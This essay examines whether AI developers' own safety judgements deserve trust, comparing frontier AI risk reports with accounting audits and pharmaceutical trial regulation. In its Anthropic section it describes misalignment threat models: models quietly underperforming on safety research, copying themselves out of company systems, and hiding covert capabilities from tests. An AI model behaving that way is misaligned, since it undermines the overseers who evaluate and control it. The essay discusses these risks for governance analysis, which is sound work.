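# Expertise Monopoly and Missing External Standards in AI Safety Assessment

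## Who judges whether a frontier AI model is safe

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For each new model, the company that trained it (its developer) must decide whether the risk is low enough to let customers use it, or even to let its own staff use it. A model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone with little training make a biological weapon or by tampering with the research of the company that runs it. The developer's own employees usually make the decision. They know the model better than anyone else does, but their employer has a financial interest in the outcome.

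Paid judgement of this kind is common outside AI. Companies pay the auditors who sign off their accounts, and a physician may earn more from one treatment than from another. But an outsider can check the auditor's opinion against a written standard, and a second physician can examine the same patient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, ranks the outside scrutiny of AI systems below that of consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains.

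Two gaps might explain the difference. One is the lack of an external standard, meaning a criterion written by someone other than the assessed party, fixed before the results came in, and precise enough for a second assessor to apply. The other is an expertise monopoly, where only the assessed party, or people who depend on it, have the access and skill to assess it. Either can exist without the other. A field can have clear rules that only insiders can apply, or many capable outsiders but no agreed rules.

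AI companies do give some outsiders access. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, and Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January, most outside assessment still relied on public information and publicly available products.

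### One judgement, from test to rating

Anthropic's judgements about the risk from its models are fairly easy to follow because it publishes long risk reports. A risk report is a developer's published argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. The first in Anthropic's series was a pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), which came out with an internal review by two named reviewers and an independent review by METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August 14 is 186 pages long and covers events up to July 15. The two most important models in it are Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to a small number of trusted partners, and Model 2, which is unreleased.

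Judging whether a model is safe starts before any test, with the choice of which harms to look for. Anthropic chose three for its August assessment: chemical and biological weapons, the automation of research, and "misalignment in high-stakes settings", where a model with access to important systems acts in ways its makers would reject. For misalignment, staff listed eight pathways to catastrophe, from a model that quietly puts too little effort into safety research to one that copies itself out of the company's computers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that the core threats leave out attacks on computer systems. Defining misalignment also requires judgement. One condition for calling a computation inside the model misaligned is that a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

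Staff then test the models, deciding which tests to run and when to stop. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Model 2 had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. The review before its use inside the company was much shorter than a release review and consisted mostly of discussion among key people. Staff also choose the problems in a test and the score that counts as a threshold. CoBench, for example, measures how often a model can find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic has set 85% as the level at which a model could fully stand in for its research staff.

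Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer register gains in capability (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). When staff can no longer use a test to tell models apart, they have to rely more on their own impressions.

For misalignment, the interpretation takes the form of eight numbered claims. Anthropic divides the risk it covers into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, severe unknown misalignment that would appear across a broad range of situations ("pervasive"), and severe unknown misalignment that would appear only in narrow ones ("context-dependent"). For each kind,

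risk = P × H × U

where P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the harm to expect if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. The total is the sum over the three kinds. As thezvi points out, this is an accounting identity, true whatever the models are like, so all the content lies in the values. In the headline claims those values are words. Anthropic holds that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to stop catastrophic harm from the pervasive kind if it exists.

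The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic concedes that if this is false, many of the other claims fail too. The evidence comes largely from tests, and a model good at concealment might hide that skill during them. Staff must again judge how far to trust the tests.

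The developer next compares the model with its safety framework, its own policy on which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. Anthropic's framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect a week before the end of the period under review. The threshold for automated research is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic concluded that its research had become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. This is an estimate, because nobody can observe how fast the work would have gone without AI. For novel weapons, the threshold is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Staff decided that their models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet that threshold.

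A developer that writes its own safety report chooses what to emphasize and what to redact. Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 search internal messages, documents and code for anything the draft report misrepresented or omitted. The resulting review described the misalignment section as candid and largely faithful, but it also included the objection that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment. Anthropic published this criticism with the report.

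The assessment ends with someone choosing a word for the level of risk. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It thought the arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it was uncertain. It gave the same reason when it released a later model, Claude Fable 5.1. Senior people at the company had argued for both ratings. As thezvi observes, no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and he was inclined to say "medium".

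Anthropic itself has used the words loosely. A table in an earlier report in the series, its February *Risk Report* (2026), rates the risk of sabotage by models as "very low but not negligible", while the text below the table describes the risks from all the priority threats as low. In June, Anthropic wrote that its assessment of alignment risk for Mythos 5 "remains" low, but two months later it announced a rise to low. Anthropic probably used "low" to cover both "very low" and "low", but readers have to guess that.

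A rating does not settle whether to go ahead. In February Anthropic concluded that continuing to develop and deploy AI passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because doing so kept the company in a position to do several potentially beneficial things. To make that judgment, someone must weigh a catastrophe of uncertain probability against benefits that include the developer's own place in the industry.

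Outsiders get involved after all this, if at all. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's governance, has been able to request an external review of risk reports since April 2026. The Trust did not request one in August. METR did review the misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company could veto publication.

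### Leaning, lying and getting it wrong

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a judgement knows relevant things that the other cannot find out. The redacted incident is an example. Anthropic says it withholds some safety information because the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, as details of computing power and training are. Even if these reasons are good, outsiders still lack the information. Brundage and colleagues note that public information about frontier models rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or lets a reader work out whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

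A person has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose from the outcome of a judgement they make, whether or not they act on that interest. Anthropic wants its outside evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A developer's own staff cannot be financially independent of the company, since it at least pays their salaries. The review that Anthropic obtained from its own model begins with a similar disclosure: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models".

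Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion one wants through reasoning one believes is fair. It differs from both lying and honest error. Suppose a team gives a model ten attempts at a dangerous task, and it succeeds once. An employee who believes the success was real but reports ten failures is lying. An employee who misreads the log and reports ten failures has made an honest mistake. A third employee scrutinizes the success, finds a decent reason to discount it (perhaps the answer was in the training data), and never asks whether something equally ordinary, such as a crashed tool, explains some of the nine failures. This employee would sincerely deny any bias, but scrutinizing only the unwelcome result is motivated reasoning, even if the reason for discounting it is correct.

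The August report describes what looks like an honest mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there during that period. The Next Web reported that a setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic had not considered these platforms when it published a rating of "very low" in February. After finding the gap, it changed the February rating to "low".

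New information corrected the rating in this case, as it usually can when the error is innocent. Bias is harder to correct, because the same habit that led assessors to the error can also lead them to explain the new information away. A single case seldom shows which kind of error occurred. People who expect a reassuring answer may search less hard for gaps, and a gap they miss for that reason looks like any other oversight to an outsider.

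The difference between deception and bias also affects what an audit can guarantee. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and at the highest an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. A developer could meet that standard even if its staff, without deceiving anyone, had favored the company at every step, from choosing the tests to describing the results.

### The argument

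The argument for discounting developers' conclusions about their own models has five premises. Another term in the argument, "peer check", means that a competent person with no stake in the answer repeats or inspects the assessment.

1. In accounting and medicine, external standards and peer checks limit paid judgement and expose its errors.
2. Frontier AI has no comparable standard for "safe enough".
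3. Developers hold most of the access to frontier models and employ many of the people with the skill to assess them.
4. Where standards are loose, people with an interest in the answer can lean towards it without noticing.
5. Where outsiders cannot redo the work, they seldom find the lean.

Therefore, a developer's judgement that its model is safe deserves less weight than the expertise of its authors alone would earn.

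Brundage and colleagues make a similar argument when they say outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that approach in other industries. The argument above is more about unintentional error.

Loose standards leave more room for bias by widening the range of conclusions an assessor could defend from the same evidence. In August, that range ran at least from "very low" to "low" inside Anthropic, and one outside reader of the same pages would have chosen "medium". Concentrated expertise doesn't change this range, but it makes it less likely that anyone notices where in the range the assessor's conclusion falls, or why.

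The conclusion concerns only how far a verdict of "low" risk should move a reader's opinion. It does not imply that the models are dangerous or that the people who assess them are dishonest. As an invented example, suppose experts with no stake in the matter call a model's risk "low" in 90 out of 100 cases when it is low, and in 10 out of 100 when it is not. Their verdict is then nine times as probable if the risk is low as if it is not, so a reader who started out undecided should end up 90% confident that it is low. If equally skilled experts have a stake, and an unnoticed bias raises the 10 to 30, the same verdict is only three times as probable, and the reader should be only 75% confident. If outsiders could repeat the work, they would catch some of those 20 extra errors, and the reader could be somewhat more confident.

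## What external standards and peer checks do in accounting and medicine

By definition, an external standard is written by outsiders, set before the results, and precise enough that a second competent assessor would reach much the same verdict. To be useful for checking paid judgement, it must also carry consequences for failure. A speed limit meets all four conditions because drivers don't set it, the sign is up before they arrive, two officers with radar guns will read nearly the same speed, and a driver who breaks the limit pays a fine.

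A company that writes its own rule can write one it expects to pass, and a company that picks the rule after seeing the results can choose one that those results satisfy. If competent assessors often disagree, a client can hire the lenient one, and nobody can show that the lenient one was wrong. If failure has no consequences, the other marks make little difference. Few real standards fully meet all four. Agreement between assessors is the hardest to get, because most professional work involves estimates.

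Accounting and medicine are good places to test whether external standards limit paid judgement and expose its errors, because both professions have had such standards for decades and people have counted the failures.

### Four layers of rules for company accounts

A company's accounts are its managers' report on its performance, and managers whose pay depends on the share price want that report to look good. An outside accountant, called an auditor, checks the accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. The company pays the auditor, much as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their debt. The auditor therefore also has an interest in a favorable report, because a dissatisfied client may end the contract.

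Before 1933, no general federal law in the United States required companies to publish audited accounts. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies selling new shares or bonds to the public to disclose audited accounts. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required companies whose securities trade on exchanges to report regularly, and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both laws.

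Reporting rules determine what goes into a company's accounts. The SEC has the legal power to write these rules but has left most of the work to private bodies, which since 1973 has meant the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Companies lobby the board, sometimes successfully, but no company writes the rules for its own accounts.

Auditing rules cover how an auditor must test a company's accounts, for example by asking customers to confirm what they owe or by watching staff count the stock. These rules make it possible to identify a poor audit even when the accounts are right. Until 2002 the accountants' own professional association wrote them.

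An accountant needs a state licence to sign an audit opinion in the United States. The licence requires a university-level education, a uniform national exam and supervised experience, and a state board can take it away. Licensing is a weak check on any single judgement, but it produces many people outside any given company who could make the same judgement.

Independent inspection of auditors came last, after the collapse of Enron, a Houston energy company that had hidden debts and losses in partnerships it left out of its accounts. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for Enron. The large audit firms reviewed one another then, and Deloitte had just reviewed Andersen's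 quality control and passed it. Deloitte had the skill for the job, but it belonged to the same small group of firms, and another of them would in turn review Deloitte.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the SEC that writes the auditing rules for public companies and inspects the firms that apply them. Only two of its five board members may be, or have been, certified public accountants.

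Failing to meet auditing standards can end a firm. In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred B F Borgers and its owner from auditing public companies and fined them $14 million, after finding that the firm had ignored PCAOB standards in audit work for more than 1,500 filings. Milder failures have lighter consequences. If inspectors criticize a firm's quality control, their criticisms stay confidential as long as the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Otherwise the PCAOB publishes them, as it did for two earlier reports on September 1 (PCAOB 2026).

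### When a company may book a sale

An example shows how a reporting rule affects a judgement. Suppose a company sells a machine and two years of support for a single price of $1,200. The customer pays in full, and the company delivers the machine on December 31. The company must then decide how much of the $1,200 counts as this year's revenue.

Without a rule, a manager could defend booking almost any share of the $1,200 now. The customer has signed and paid, which could justify booking all of it. The company still owes two years of work, so a very cautious manager might book nothing until the support ends. Bias could therefore shift the figure by as much as $1,200, and a manager who is short of the annual target has a reason to book the full amount.

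The American rule on revenue, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued in 2014, has five steps. The company identifies the contract, identifies the separate promises in it (here the machine and the support), works out the total price, splits that price in proportion to what each item would cost on its own, and books each part when it delivers that part. If the machine alone sells for $1,000 and the support alone for $500, the machine's share is

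$1,200 × 1,000 / (1,000 + 500) = $800

The company books $800 this year and $200 in each of the next two.

Some judgement is still needed when the company never sells support separately, because someone has to estimate its price. If reasonable accountants could put it anywhere from $400 to $600, the machine's share falls between $750 and $857, so the room for bias has shrunk from $1,200 to $107. A manager who wants more revenue this year can still argue for the $400 estimate, but an auditor knows which number to question, can ask for the evidence behind it, and can redo the division.

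Audits often go wrong when auditors test estimates. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that failures in testing estimates were among the most common serious deficiencies in the latest inspections of BDO and Grant Thornton, the two smallest of the six largest American audit firms.

The rule also doesn't stop managers from altering their results by changing how they run the business. A manager who needs revenue in December can offer a discount to customers who take delivery early, and the accounts will record the sale correctly.

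### What inspectors find when they check the auditors

A PCAOB inspection is a peer check with legal force. Inspectors choose which audits to look at, and the firm has no say. They read the auditors' working papers for selected parts of each audit and interview the team. If they still see a problem after discussing it with the firm, they write it up, and the firm can respond in writing before the finding goes into a report. The most serious findings, which appear in Part I.A of the report, are that the auditor signed the opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it.

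In 2024 the inspectors reviewed parts of more than 800 public company audits at 171 firms and found such a deficiency in 39% of them, down from 46% the year before, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The rate had previously risen from 29% in 2020 to 34% in 2021 and 40% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025).

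Firms vary widely around that average. In 2024 the rate was 20% at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit about 80% of the American stock market by value, and 61% at the small firms that belong to no global network and are inspected by the board every three years. Inspectors faulted an even higher share of brokerage audits, 66% of those they picked in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

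Newer figures for the six largest firms came out on August 13, 2026. The years are those of the inspections.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, put the rate at 13% across the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed at these firms in 2025, half the 2024 rate. The 39% figure covers firms of every size, so the 13% doesn't replace it.

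These percentages don't estimate the share of all audits that are bad, because inspectors pick mostly risky audits, with some random selection, and concentrate on the difficult parts. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits led a company to correct its accounts. This is only partly reassuring, because corrections often begin with the company or its auditor, and neither is keen to find that one is needed.

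### Doubts about the inspector

The Big Four's rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year, which means either that audits have improved or that the PCAOB has become more lenient. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked in the board's legal office for 12 years, suspects the latter. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds of a fall that large happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been about 17%.

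Kramer's main evidence is circumstantial. A year earlier, all four firms' reports carried the same date. This time the Deloitte and KPMG reports are dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. A firm has 30 days to contest a draft report's findings with the board, and it can ask the SEC to review them after the board approves the report. Kramer thinks the most likely explanation for the staggered dates is that the board removed findings after firms complained. In a notice of eight new reports, the PCAOB (2026) also mentions that it had updated another report after an SEC determination.

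The improvement may have innocent explanations. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. PCAOB staff pointed to more on-site work, training and supervision at the larger firms to explain the smaller improvement in 2024. The choice of audits may also have changed. Inspectors don't draw a random sample, so Kramer's odds rule out only luck. He concedes that he is speculating. He can't check because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret, although the audit committees of the firms' clients could ask about them.

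The politics give some grounds for suspicion. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB in a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Kramer reports that Logothetis's chief of staff also worked at EY and that the SEC's chief accountant was a partner there. EY had the steepest improvement of the four firms. Kramer found no public statement on whether any of these people recused themselves from decisions about EY. Their history there makes their independence from the firm harder to establish, though it isn't surprising that people qualified to oversee large audits once worked at a large audit firm.

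The board has also become smaller. It cut its 2026 budget by 9%, to $362.1 million, reduced its workforce, and roughly halved board members' pay (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). In November 2026 it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, and a plan to 2030 that includes an overhaul of inspections (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

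PCAOB chair Logothetis wants inspectors to use each audit firm's internal assessments to find the clients and topics that deserve more scrutiny, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He said this could allow the board to inspect more audits. It would also give the firms some influence over where inspectors look. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. Both changes would move part of the checking back to the firms.

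Even so, Kramer could only make his case because the PCAOB had published a rate for each firm under the same heading every year. An outsider with no access to the working papers could see that something had changed and calculate how unlikely the change was, but couldn't say why it had happened.

### How medicine restricts the choices of people who test drugs

Physicians' experience with patients is a poor guide to whether a drug works, because many patients get better anyway and doctors tend to remember the successes. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning patients by lot to the drug or a comparison treatment, so that apart from the treatment, the groups differ only by chance. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors treating them know who got the drug, so their hopes can't bias the measurements.

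Doctors used to give certain drugs to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats. This seemed sensible because irregular beats were a known sign of danger and the drugs made them more regular. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of 1991, patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those who did not.

But whoever runs a trial still has many choices to make. A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other things. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If a useless drug is tried against ten unrelated outcomes, the probability that at least one looks significant is

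1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Researchers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the results will often have something good to report. This can happen without dishonesty, because they may come to believe that the outcome that worked was the important one all along.

Trial registration is meant to prevent that choice. Before the trial starts, researchers enter its design and primary outcome (the one result they will use to judge the drug) in a public register. The main American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of their results.

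Drug regulators apply an older and stricter check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets the plan for a trial before it begins. A company that wants to sell a drug must submit the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. FDA reviewers analyse the data themselves and judge each trial by its original primary outcome.

Systematic reviews come at the end of the process. Reviewers write down in advance how they will search for trials and which ones they will accept, then combine the results, so that another team could repeat the work. This guards against reviewers citing only their favourite trials, but it can't do much about trials that nobody published.

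### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist, and colleagues used the FDA's files to measure how far the medical literature differed from the evidence. Their study, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), covers 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. For each trial, they compared the FDA's verdict with what medical journals had published, if anything. The counts below are based on summaries by NEJM Clinician and by Begley, in *Antidepressants beware the file drawer effect*.

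| FDA's verdict | Trials | In print as positive | In print as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published paper would have found that 48 of 51 trials (94%) favoured the drug. The FDA judged that only 38 of 74 trials (51%) did.

The journals also overstated the drugs' average benefit by about a third. Researchers measure an antidepressant's benefit as the difference between the drug and placebo groups, divided by the typical spread of patients' scores. That figure was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The FDA figure was 10% below the published one for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% below for nefazodone, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

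This comparison comes unusually close to measuring bias directly, because the trials and patients were the same. The companies decided what to send to journals and how to describe it, while the FDA had the full set of trials and a primary outcome fixed in advance. The comparison can't distinguish deliberate concealment from motivated reasoning, and journal editors may not have been interested in some of the unpublished trials. But chance doesn't explain why 37 of the 38 successful trials were published accurately, compared with only 3 of the 36 others.

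Journals ask outside experts to review papers before publication, but this peer review evidently missed the problem. The reviewers had the skill, and most had no stake in the drug. But they usually saw only the manuscript, so they couldn't compare it with the original plan, and they couldn't review papers that were never submitted.

Fourteen years later Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise for four newer drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, 7 (47%) were reported honestly, compared with 4 of 37 (11%) for the older drugs, by the update's slightly different count. The overstatement of benefit had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared in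 a second analysis restricted to doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

Of the remaining eight trials, six were never published. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a combined paper. When patients drop out of a trial, analysts have to choose how to fill in their missing scores. The FDA's analysis used the method that the trial plan specified for the main result. Combining the two trials that way gives an effect of 0.10, which is not significant. The paper used a different method, got a significant result, and put it in the abstract. It gave the disappointing results of the separate trials several pages into the results section. Statisticians can defend either method, but someone switched methods between the plan and the headline result, and people who read only the paper were unlikely to notice.

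Eight of the 30 trials listed in the update have no registry number, including all six unpublished trials. All 22 with a number were published in some form, which fits the idea that a public record makes a trial harder to suppress. But several of the unregistered trials may be older, from years when few trials were registered. The two desvenlafaxine trials in the combined paper both had registry numbers, which made them findable but did not prevent them from being presented favourably.

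Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role in the improvement. But they acknowledge that it might have happened without the rules, because lawsuits and bad publicity had made companies selling antidepressants more careful. The newer trials were also about three times as large. Enforcement has been weak, with the government leaving more than $5 billion in potential fines for unreported results uncollected.

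### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials were in the public register before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

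The paper suggests that researchers may previously have been choosing the outcome that worked. Its evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on an outcome other than the declared primary one. If those researchers had been free to pick, nearly half might have reported a success, which is not far from the old rate.

Several other explanations for the fall in the success rate fit the evidence poorly. The later trials were no more likely to compare the drug with an existing treatment, which would have made success harder. Of the later trials, 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Industry support also continued, with companies contributing money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. Unpublished failures can't explain the fall either, because the institute's large trials are nearly always published, and hiding failures would raise the success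 rate.

The change has other possible explanations. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute had also become more involved in designing the trials, taking a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their data can't establish that registration caused the change.

Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials in their list began before the register opened in 2000, so those researchers can't have registered before they started. They may have registered before they saw the results, which is what matters most for preventing a switch of outcome, but many large trials of that time already had a written plan that named a primary outcome. The drop from 57% to 8% therefore probably reflects a general tightening of how people ran and reported these trials, with the register as one part of it, so it overstates what registration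 alone can do.

Registration is also far from universal. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Some journals that require advance registration have continued to publish trials without it.

### What a sponsor's money does under the rules

Trials paid for by drug companies still come out differently from other trials, so registration and regulators have not removed the effect of a sponsor's interest. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation known for careful systematic reviews, combined 75 studies that had compared industry-funded trials with others, covering more than 8,000 trials in total. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes its results as much the same as those of earlier reviews. *How Basic Scientists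 Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises an earlier Cochrane review of 48 studies, which found that industry-sponsored research was more likely to report that a product worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

Recent and prominent trials also tend to favour their sponsors' products. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded only by companies and 80% of those funded jointly with others. The full plan was available for most of the 409 trials, and those with available plans were no less favourable to the sponsor than the rest.

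Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. As Kaplan and Irvin point out, a company spends its money on drugs it expects to work, while a public institute may prefer questions on which experts disagree. A sponsor can also follow every rule and still tilt the result, for instance by testing its drug against a weak competitor or a low dose of a good one. Registration doesn't prevent this, because it commits the sponsor to a comparison in advance without requiring that the comparison be fair.

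An academic whose name is on a paper may also depend on the sponsor for the data. In *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012) compared the plans and publications of 69 industry-sponsored trials from *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. Only one of the trials had academic authors enter the data into the study database without the sponsor or a company working for it. Other researchers could get the data directly for only five of the 409 recent trials.

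### Preventing bias and measuring it

Accounting and medicine may seem odd models, given how often their own checks fail. After more than 20 years of inspections, inspectors faulted 39% of the audits they reviewed. About half of the failed trials of newer antidepressants were not reported honestly to doctors, and sponsored studies still tend to favor the sponsor.

The objection is fair if the claim is that standards and peer checks prevent bias, because the evidence for that is suggestive at best. After the rules tightened, failed antidepressant trials became more visible and heart trials reported less favourable results, but much else changed in the same years. In accounting, the deficiency rate rose from 2020 to 2023 and then fell under broadly the same rules, and it counts careless audits as well as biased ones. There is also no version of American accounting without its rules to compare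 against. Better evidence on prevention comes from experiments, including laboratory studies of auditors' judgement and a field trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Standards and peer checks can also make errors measurable, and the evidence for this is much stronger. The 39% could be calculated because auditing has written rules and an inspector has a legal right to read the working papers. Turner could compare 51% with 94% because the FDA had a complete set of trials with fixed outcomes. A critic with only the journals might have suspected that 48 successes out of 51 was too good to be true, but would have had nothing to compare it with.

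In both accounting and medicine, checkers needed more than a written standard. Journal reviewers had the expertise to spot a switched outcome but missed it because they lacked the files. Deloitte presumably could have examined Andersen's work closely, but it had little reason to be harsh. The errors came to light when someone had a fixed criterion, access to the full record, and no strong interest in a favorable result.

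The first premise of the argument about AI developers therefore needs to be narrowed. Accounting and medicine support the claim that external standards and peer checks expose errors in paid judgement more strongly than the claim that they limit those errors. Exposing errors is valuable even if the bias remains. Someone relying on a KPMG audit can look up how often inspectors found the firm's work inadequate, and a doctor who knows Turner's results can adjust for the bias in a glowing literature by roughly the right amount. Without such measurements, readers have to guess how much to adjust.

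Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit for AI modeled on the PCAOB. This "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB has produced more than 20 years of comparable measurements of a profession that used to assess itself. But the PCAOB's recent history also suggests that the people who appoint its board and set its budget may be able to change what it measures, and that outsiders might notice only from an odd set of dates.

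## What frontier AI has in place of an external standard

The second premise of the argument about AI developers is that frontier AI has no standard for "safe enough" comparable to those in accounting and medicine. Existing rules include developers' own safety frameworks, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI under which companies can seek certification. Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). The code, the law, the ISO standard and the Accord all leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable, usually in its safety framework.

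### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

*Responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who worked with METR to develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and wanted them to make companies work on safeguards with more urgency. A company that had promised not to train a more capable model without better security would have a commercial reason to build it.

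Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds. A model crosses the one for known types of chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For such a model, the policy recommends that the developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It lists some likely parts of this argument, such as restrictions that users can't reliably get around. But it doesn't quantify significant help, specify a test to detect it, or give a criterion for a strong argument.

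Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for anyone to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It admits that not specifying the tests in advance has a drawback, because one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Ultimately it would like third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough. So Anthropic doesn't offer its framework as a substitute for an external standard.

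Anthropic's policy was more definite until October 2024, when it relied on tests specified in advance, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold scale-up of the model. Anthropic replaced these with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests may miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that the best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

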